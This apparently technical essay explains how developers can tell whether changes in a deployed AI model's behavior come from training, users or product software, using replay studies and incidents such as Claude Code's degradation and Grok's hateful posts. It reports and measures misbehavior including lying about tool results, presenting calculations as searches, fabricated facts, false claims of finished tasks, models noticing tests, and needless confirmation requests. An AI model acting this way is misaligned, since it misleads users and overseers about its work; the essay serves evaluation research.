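A developer can also randomize without recruiting participants. In an A/B test, software randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update before its full release. On average, the groups then have the same tastes, including ones that nobody measured.

Some users will undo the assignment. If the developer switches on a playful personality for half of its users, and 60% of that half turn it off, the developer should still count everyone in their assigned group. Comparing users by the setting they ended up with would bring back self-selection. Suppose the pet phrase is 2 percentage points more common in the group assigned the playful personality. If the setting affects only those who keep it, and nobody in the other group turns it on, the effect on the 40% who kept it is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 percentage points. That estimate applies to people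 who are content with a playful model, and the effect on others could be different.

An A/B test also assumes that one user's assignment doesn't affect another user's conversations. That assumption may not hold for something like the goblins, because people in one group could post funny examples online and people in the other group could start asking about them.

Randomly assigning the Nerdy setting would have measured the combined effect of its system prompt, the model's training under that prompt and everything users said in response, but not the effect of the reward alone.

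### Matching and weighting

Developers can't always run an A/B test. Testing the effect of refusals, for example, would require deliberately answering some dangerous requests, and an experiment can't recreate last year's traffic. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) instead uses public chat logs to estimate whether users leave after a model refuses a request. A model's output is partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. The paper uses an embedding and a risk score to compare refusals with answers to similar prompts.

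For the open model Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. Adjusting for the prompt reduced this difference to 3 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the raw difference arose because the model refused risky prompts more often, and people who send such prompts tend to leave sooner anyway. For three early versions of GPT-4, the adjustment changed the estimates far less, so it's hard to guess in advance how much self-selection matters.

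Matching assumes that no unmeasured cause affects both which group a conversation is in and the outcome. This is fairly plausible for refusals, because chance decides some of them, but less plausible for personality settings, which users choose. Matches can also be loose. One pair in Kireyev's data had a similarity of 0.90 out of 1, but one user wanted something bad to say while cursing at neighbors and the other wanted something harmful to say while destroying someone's house. For a verbal tic, the tone of a request may matter more than its topic, and two requests on the same topic can have very different tones.

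Kireyev also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn each result. For 6 of the 13 main estimates, it would have to make the odds of a refusal differ by a factor of more than 3 between matched prompts. A developer could do the same calculation for a difference between personality settings.

Weighting uses all the conversations instead of looking for pairs. Suppose fantasy makes up 40% of Nerdy responses and 5% of other responses, with these invented goblin rates:

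| | Nerdy, per 1,000 | Other, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | 20 | 10 |
| Everything else | 2 | 1 |
| All responses | 9.2 | 1.45 |

The raw ratio is 6.3, although Nerdy only doubles the rate within each topic. To correct for the difference in topics, the developer weights each fantasy response outside Nerdy by 40 ÷ 5 = 8 and every other response outside Nerdy by 60 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.63. The other traffic then has the same mix of topics as Nerdy. Its rate becomes 4.6 per 1,000, and the ratio falls to 2.

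When there are many properties, the developer trains a model to estimate *e*, the probability that a conversation with given properties belongs to Nerdy, and weights each conversation outside Nerdy by *e* / (1 − *e*). The weights become very large when *e* is close to 1, so a few unusual conversations can determine the result. Weighting and matching both need overlap, meaning similar conversations in both groups. Kireyev had to exclude Llama-2-13b-chat from the main results because it refused 68% of risky prompts, often so predictably that there were too few comparable answers. The same problem would arise for a personality whose users make requests that nobody else makes.

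A few persistent users can also mislead an investigator. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, refusals seemed to make people 8 points *more* likely to continue, with a wide margin of error. In 78% of the nonempty replies after a refusal, users retried or escalated the refused request. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 2 points.

Even a correct estimate may apply only to the users it came from. With the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced continued use by 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts.

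### Following the same users

A developer can also compare the responses each user gets before and after switching settings, which removes the influence of tastes that stay constant. To remove changes that affect everyone, such as a new model, the developer subtracts the change among users who didn't switch. If goblin mentions rise from 1 to 5 per 1,000 responses for those who switch to Nerdy and from 1 to 2 for those who don't, the estimated effect is (5 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 3 per 1,000.

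This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had switched. This assumption fails if people switch because their interests have changed. Someone who starts running a fantasy game in April might turn on Nerdy the same week, and would have seen more goblins under any setting. Phang and colleagues had a similar problem when they followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. A small number had increasingly emotional conversations, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in those people's lives was responsible.

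A switch that the developer imposes is more informative, because users don't choose when it happens. When OpenAI retired Nerdy, all its users lost the setting. OpenAI published the overall drop in goblin mentions, but it could also have compared the former Nerdy users with everyone else under the Default personality. Any remaining difference would be mostly due to what those users asked for and how they asked. If the ratio had fallen from 78 to 2, the users would account for roughly a factor of 2. The other factor of 39 would come from the setting, meaning its system prompt and whatever the model had learned to do under it.

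## Does replaying old conversations separate the model from its users?

Matching and weighting adjust for differences between conversations after the fact. Replay avoids these differences by having a new model answer messages from the old model's conversations. Both models then receive the same topic, tone and earlier messages, so the user's taste can't explain a difference between their answers.

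Anthropic's stress test for sycophancy replayed old conversations chosen because earlier models had done badly in them. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues published in June 2026, replays a random sample instead, so it can estimate how often a behavior would occur in ordinary traffic. OpenAI built it to forecast a new model's misbehavior before release, but an investigator can use the same measurements to work out whether a change came from the model or its users.

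### How Deployment Simulation works

Call the old model *Y* and the new one *X*. The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI's software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. *X* writes the next response in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has named yet.
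4. The researchers settle on a grader for each behavior and count how often the behavior occurs.
5. After *X*'s release, they run the same graders on its real traffic to check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues write *r*(*X*→*Y*) for the rate of a behavior when model *X* answers messages from users' conversations with model *Y*. The realized rate, *r*(*X*), is the rate in *X*'s own traffic after release. For hateful content, *r*(5.4→5.2) was 25.1 per 100,000 responses and *r*(5.4) was 39.0.

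The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the reasoning versions of four models. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic in March 2026, and about 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded only the last response in each conversation, and for the dishonesty categories it also read the model's reasoning.

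Replay also largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations. The model reasoned that someone might be checking its work in 0.08% of replayed conversations and 0.12% of real ones. In traditional tests, that rate ranged from 0.8% to 76%.

### Predicting the direction of a change

Williams and colleagues compared replay with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. That test covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The realized rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

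Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. None of the models produced extremist content on that test, so it predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times out of 10. The cutoff of 1.5 also helps replay, and nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Replay still looks like the better guide, but its lead is smaller on both of these counts than in the comparison of 92% with 54%.

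Replay has the advantage of covering any behavior a grader can label. Across all tracked categories, it correctly predicted whether a behavior's rate would rise or fall for 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI puts the median error in the predicted rates at a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior occurs 10 times per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

### A tie with the simplest forecast

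Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would beat a forecast of no change, in which GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. The results did not support it. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, realized | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
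| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If *K* of *N* responses show a behavior, a forecast *p* has the score

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and a lower score is better. Replay scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66).

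This score gives common behaviors the most weight. Replay lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a threefold rise. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The overall result therefore depends heavily on these three categories, and a different set of behaviors could easily have reversed it.

A single typing error temporarily reversed the result. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. In the new forecasts, replay did slightly better than the no-change forecast (*p* = 0.20) and much better than Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006).

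Then the team found two mistakes. The registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. A programming error had also weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. With both corrected, replay fell slightly behind the no-change forecast, and its advantage over Challenging Prompts shrank (*p* = 0.047). The corrections made OpenAI's own method look worse, so it's unlikely that the team adjusted the analysis in its favor. But the corrections came after the outcomes were known, so Williams and colleagues don't count the remaining advantage over Challenging Prompts as confirmation.

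Replay was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly to be expected, because a no-change forecast necessarily does badly when rates change. Still, an investigator usually starts from a behavior that has changed, and a no-change forecast can't help explain it.

### Where the errors come from

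A replay forecast can be wrong because GPT-5.4's users had different conversations from GPT-5.2's, or because the replay environment differed from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations:

*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.2) = [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.2)] × [*r*(5.4) / *r*(5.4→5.4)].

Within each bracket, the model stays the same. Only the source of the conversations changes in the first bracket, and only the environment changes in the second, from replay to the live product. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

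The replay environment caused a large part of the overall error and most of the biggest misses. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

One replay forecast was for calculator hacking, where the model presents a calculation as a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it in replayed conversations before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If differences in the conversations account for a factor of at most 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that most such errors arose because their replays used different sampling software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

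An error like this could badly mislead someone looking for a cause. GPT-5.2's realized rate was 11.0, so the forecast of 1.7 suggested that the new model had nearly stopped calculator hacking. An investigator who trusted the replay would have blamed users for the rise to 35.2.

### Comparing one replay with another

It's safer to compare two replays than to compare a replay with live traffic. If both models answer the same conversations in the same environment, *r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*Y*→*Y*) measures the effect of changing the model. The whole change in the realized rate is then the product of three factors:

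- **Model:** *r*(*X*→*Y*) / *r*(*Y*→*Y*)
- **Conversations:** *r*(*X*→*X*) / *r*(*X*→*Y*)
- **Environment:** [*r*(*X*) / *r*(*X*→*X*)] ÷ [*r*(*Y*) / *r*(*Y*→*Y*)]

The environment factor is 1 if replay distorts both models' rates equally.

Hateful content became 2.2 times as common from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In replayed conversations, the rate was 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. If both models were answering GPT-5.2's conversations, changing the model multiplied the rate by about 1.8, which accounts for most of the increase.

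By contrast, the realized rate of sexual content rose from 53.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.1 to 88.7 in GPT-5.2, while the replayed rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8. This was the only one of the 13 large changes in the comparison with Challenging Prompts whose direction replay got wrong. For the next release, the paper lists a replayed rate of 100.3 for GPT-5.2, apparently on that model's own conversations. If so, and if the replay software had not changed, the factors are roughly 0.67 for the model, 2.7 for the conversations and 0.94 for the environment. GPT-5.2 would then have had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 on the same requests, but a developer who compared only the realized rates would have looked for a fault in its training.

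### Rates that drift while the model stays the same

Williams and colleagues also measured how much misbehavior rates varied from week to week within a single deployment. They used GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because the GPT-5.4 sample covered too short a period. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

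OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, and the researchers warn that these changes confound the comparison. The result is therefore not clear evidence that users matter more than models. Sampling noise probably contributes to the variation too. The 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations cover about seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. About 5 in every 100,000 responses were unsafe ones about self-harm, so a typical week would have one or two, and the weekly rate could easily triple by chance.

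Whatever the cause, comparing a rate before and after a release requires more than one measurement from each period. If the rate often changes by 50% within a deployment, a 50% rise after a release is weak evidence of a change in the new model. The 64% rise in goblin mentions under ChatGPT's Default personality might be ordinary variation, but the fortyfold rise under Nerdy is surely too large for that.

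A developer can plot the weekly rate for a month or two before and after the release and mark each system-prompt change. It can also have one model replay conversations from different weeks under a fixed system prompt. Any variation beyond sampling noise would then come from the conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

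### What the old model leaves behind

Replay holds the user's messages fixed, but the model in the original conversation helped shape them. If GPT-5.2 was more likely than GPT-5.1 to begin an erotic story, more of its users would have asked for the next scene. Those requests would count toward the conversations factor for sexual content, even though the model's earlier replies had prompted them.

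Replayed conversations also contain the old model's answers. Suppose a developer replays GPT-5.4 conversations with a new model that has no goblin habit of its own. Some of those conversations contain "little goblin", and the new model may copy the phrase. Replay would then understate how much the habit had weakened. The developer could check for this by replaying only opening messages, which come before any of the old model's answers, though that would miss habits that develop later in a conversation.

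Each replay also stops after one response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. This result is reassuring for the tracked categories, which a grader can judge from a single response, but less so for habits that become a problem only through repetition, such as ending every message with the same offer.

Old conversations can't include requests that people start making only after a new model can handle them. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

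### Replaying conversations with tools

An agent session can include hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and databases. Their contents have usually changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast.

OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared the real end of a session with one simulated by GPT-5.5 and had to pick the real one. When the simulating model had none of the extra material, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6%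 of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Fooling a judge doesn't guarantee accurate rates, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions. Its misbehavior rates were close to the real ones. This is easier than simulating sessions for a new model, because a model replaying its own session will often make the same tool calls, and the simulating model can copy the original results. When a new model makes different calls, the simulating model has fewer original results to copy, so the environment could be least accurate where the two models differ most.

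### What outsiders can do with WildChat

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, the public collection that Anthropic's outside partners used for practice. It contains a million conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of them, then compared the results with real traffic:

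| Source of conversations | Average error in the predicted rate |
|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | 1.75-fold |
| WildChat | 2.44-fold |

WildChat predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That's accurate enough to roughly rank common problems, but not to detect a modest change between two versions.

The errors vary widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the analysis with two more models. For the six categories most connected to agent work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat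 produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the honesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

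This method should work well for verbal habits, since anyone can count a word without seeing the model's reasoning. With 100,000 responses, an outsider has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a habit that occurs 3 times per 100,000. The LessWrong author who looked for goblins with ten tries per prompt had a much lower chance. Even with more tries, that author could only have measured the models as OpenAI offers them to programmers. Sheahan and Carroll ran WildChat through OpenAI's full safety software and note that their comparison "reflects deployed-system behavior rather than the model in isolation". An outsider without that software or ChatGPT's system prompt might get less accurate results.

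Outsiders can also compare different companies' models on the same requests. Sheahan and Carroll sampled responses from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each response was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and for these the WildChat and Petri rankings nearly matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favor models from OpenAI, its developer.

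### From the model to its training

When two models answer the same conversations in the same environment and one misbehaves more, the difference must come from the models or from sampling noise. Replay can therefore rule out a change in users' requests as the cause. It can't show which training component caused the difference, because successive releases usually differ in many components.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misbehavior by replaying internal Codex traffic. It reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had made alignment improvements throughout Astra's training, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of responses in reinforcement learning. Any one of these changes, or several together, could have halved the flags. Replaying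 the tasks more often would measure the improvement more precisely, but it wouldn't show which change produced it. To find out, OpenAI would have to replay the tasks with two models that differ in only one component.

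## Could the cause lie outside training?

A product's behavior can change even if its model stays the same. The developer may have edited the system prompt, changed a default setting or introduced a bug in the software that assembles the model's input. Replay can miss causes like these, because it rebuilds each conversation in a copy of the product. If a bug deletes part of the conversation history only in live sessions, the replay may still include that part.

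A behavior confined to one product should raise this possibility early, since other products often run the same model with different prompts and software.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and careless. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

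| Change | Period | Models | Sessions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new prompt |

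The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for general office work), but not the API, through which programmers send requests directly to the model.

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse in Anthropic's internal tests but was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it. Anthropic restored the higher default after users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

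The caching bug came from an attempt to make old sessions resume faster. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. As Claude lost more of that record, it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

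Anthropic added the length limits to counter a trained habit, Opus 4.7's tendency to be wordier than its predecessor. The prompt line allowed up to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Together with other prompt changes, it made Claude's code worse.

### Why it looked like one decline

Anthropic explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Someone who used Opus 4.6 at the default effort and often returned to old sessions could have noticed one decline on March 4 and another on March 26. Someone who set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until April 16. None of the three changes was active between April 10 and April 16.

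A breakdown by product or model would have diluted the caching bug's effect. Suppose 10% of sessions had been idle for over an hour, and serious mistakes in those sessions rose from 5% to 15%. The overall rate would rise only from 5% to 6%, which could easily pass for ordinary weekly variation. To see the threefold increase, an investigator would have to split the traffic by whether a session had been idle for that long, and few people would think to do that unless they already suspected the cause.

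How often people encountered the bug also depended on how they worked. Willison had 11 idle sessions open when he wrote about the incident, after closing dozens more, and estimated that he did more prompting in sessions like these than in new ones, so he would have encountered the bug often. Anthropic's staff encountered it less, partly because many of them used internal test versions of Claude Code. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testing the public version didn't reliably reveal it either. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

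An investigation like this doesn't always find a large cause. OpenAI's Codex team looked into similar complaints in 2025, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults and gradual shifts in behavior. New features, including compaction, which condenses the history of a long session, had encouraged some of the shifts.

### Stella Laurenzo's analysis

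While Anthropic was still investigating, Stella Laurenzo posted an analysis of Claude Code logs on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her as the senior director of AI at AMD, a chip company. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, 2026. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026), the developer who supplied the logs, notes that Claude wrote the text of the analysis.

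Its main measure, the number of files Claude read per edit, fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Users interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the second.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the developer wrote the script in response to those incidents, so the lack of earlier detections means little unless someone also ran it on the older logs.

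The analysis's hypothesis was that Claude had begun to think less, and that Anthropic had hidden this by removing the reasoning from view. The reasoning disappeared from the logs between March 5 and March 12. Its length after that was estimated from a signature attached to each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still available, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.971 with the text's length. By this estimate, the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before the text disappeared.

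Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the interface, not how much the model thought. He named two other changes. Opus 4.6 had launched with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and this became the default on February 9. The lower effort setting followed in early March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a drop in late February.

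Cherny later read five transcripts from another user, whose requests had all used high effort. Claude had invented facts, such as an API version, on turns where it did no reasoning, but had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny passed the problem to the model team and suggested turning adaptive thinking off in the meantime. That user tried it and still got poor results, while others in the discussion said it restored the earlier quality.

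### What the postmortem bore out

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that Laurenzo's reported symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, though the postmortem did not verify all of her claims. The symptoms do match, but the dates match much less well. The ratio of reads to edits fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. It reached its low of 1.6 in the week of March 30, so about three quarters of the fall came before Anthropic made any of the three changes.

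The later part of the data fits better, because interruptions nearly doubled again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, in the period from March 24 to April 1, and the caching bug began on March 26. The length limits can't have contributed, because the logs end two weeks before Anthropic introduced them. The lower default may not have contributed either, since the report's author said in the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* that the problem occurred even at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off.

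Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had deteriorated, and that lost or reduced reasoning was part of the reason. It did not confirm that it had secretly rationed thinking, and its postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking. The early decline remains unexplained. It came soon after the launch of Opus 4.6, which had both new weights and a new way of allocating its thinking, so these logs can't rule out training as a cause.

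A change in how the developer used Claude could also explain some of it. The developer went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in March, across ten projects, and the number of requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. One commenter suggested that earlier agents had written so much code that the project had become hard for any model to maintain. The baseline is also small. Based on the analysis's percentages, the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 between March 8 and March 23.

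### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic had tested the length limits for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it ran prompt ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reverted the change in its April 20 release.

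The line also hurt Opus 4.6, which was already more than two months old. This result is especially useful because Opus 4.7 and the length limits reached users on the same day, so anyone disappointed with the new model could reasonably have blamed its training.

A 3% drop can easily be noise. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) reports a test in which one model answered the same 150 math problems ten times with nothing changed, and its accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1.65 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.65 × √2 ≈ 2.3 points. A developer who compared one run with the line and one without would often see a 3-point gap even if the line had no effect. Averaging ten runs of each version would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points. Comparing the two versions problem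 by problem also helps. Arnob found that 22% of pairs of runs with the same setup differed by at least 3 points, but a paired test flagged none of them.

Anthropic doesn't say how large its evaluation was, how often it repeated the test or how many lines and evaluations it tried. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The company also didn't need to be certain, since deleting a line from a prompt takes far less work than retraining a model.

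Removing lines one at a time can miss effects that depend on several lines. If two lines both ask for short answers, deleting either one leaves the other in the prompt, and neither ablation may show an improvement. Testing every combination of 20 lines would take more than a million versions of the prompt, but testing every pair would take 190. A developer could start with pairs that concern the same behavior.

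### Grok's added instructions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the code that prepared the chatbot's input on X, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update restored deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and was live for 16 hours. xAI said its other services that used Grok models were unaffected.

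In the statement Willison (2025) quotes, xAI says it "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three responsible lines. One told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. It published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each line mattered or whether one alone would have been enough.

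None of the three lines mentions Hitler, so they could only bring out hateful text the model could already write. Another model might have responded to the same instructions with mild sarcasm. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, seems to have thought the model was part of the problem. In a post reproduced by Maginative, he said he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". His complaint is compatible with xAI's finding, because the instructions can explain why the posts began on July 7 and pretraining can explain why the model was able to write them.

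New York Times reporters tested the effect of Grok's system prompts by asking it 41 political questions through its API, using prompts that xAI had deployed on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, changes to the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version without these prompts answered much more neutrally. If the same model answered each time, the prompts must account for the differences. However, Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion, so the prompts didn't override everything the model had learned.

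Grok 4, which xAI released that same month, often searched for Musk's posts when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, although its prompt contained no instruction to do so. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned it had no opinion of its own and looked for the company's. xAI added an instruction telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company had also promised a fix to the underlying model. The new instruction may have suppressed the habit, as OpenAI's line about goblins was meant to do in Codex, but it did not cause the habit.

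### Checks that separate the product from training

The developer can first send the same requests to the same model through the bare API, without the product's system prompt, memory or software. If the behavior is just as common there, it doesn't depend on the product, and training becomes the most likely cause. If it disappears, it depends on something in the product. Training could still be a cause in that case, since a model can learn a habit that appears only under certain prompts, as Zhao and colleagues' small models did with goblins.

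Even tests through the bare API depend on the software that serves the model. InfoQ (2025) describes three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, and another corrupted the output of several models. A test through the API during those weeks could have reproduced the symptoms even if nothing was wrong with the weights. Running the same requests on different hardware, or on a separately installed copy of the model, would help expose such a bug.

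A different model may also have answered. In July 2026, the score of Anthropic's Fable 5 on one debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) explains that a new safety classifier had sent nine of the twelve tasks to another model, and the benchmark gave each of those a zero. If the tasks had equal weight, solving the other three would give a score of 25, so Fable 5 had probably done well on the three tasks it received.

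Next, the developer can run the current system prompt on the previous model. If the old model shows the behavior at the same rate, the new model's training isn't needed to explain it. Anthropic's length limits lowered the scores of both Opus models, so this test supported the limits as the cause. If only the new model shows the behavior, something about that model contributes to it, even if the prompt is also necessary. This is why the fortyfold rise in mentions of goblins under the Nerdy personality suggested that its system prompt wasn't the only cause.

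Both comparisons require the developer to fix the reasoning effort, memory, tools and software version, then change one at a time. Otherwise the developer might compare the product at medium effort with the API at high effort and wrongly attribute the difference to the system prompt. Some faults also appear only after a particular session history. The caching bug would never have appeared in a test with one message per session, so the developer would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then continue it. If changing a single setting changes the behavior while the weights stay the same, that setting is a cause. With a setting like adaptive thinking, though, training may still determine how badly the model does when it can choose how much to think.

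The last check is whether the behavior's daily rate changed when the software or the model did. For Claude Code, Anthropic's *Changelog* lists each version's date and changes. If the rate jumps with a software update and no new model, the update is the more likely cause, especially if the rate falls again when the developer undoes the update. If the rate jumps only for users who received a new model, training is more likely. A gradual change that matches neither may come from the users.

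A release log can be incomplete or wrong. It may leave out experiments on the company's servers, and InfoQ reports that one user still found the length limits in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The developer should therefore save the full input the model received, the settings, and the model's identity, so that it can confirm that a change reached the sessions where the behavior appeared.

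These checks often give a mixed answer. Suppose a pet phrase appears at these invented rates per 100 responses:

| | No system prompt | Product's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| New model | 1.1 | 6.0 |

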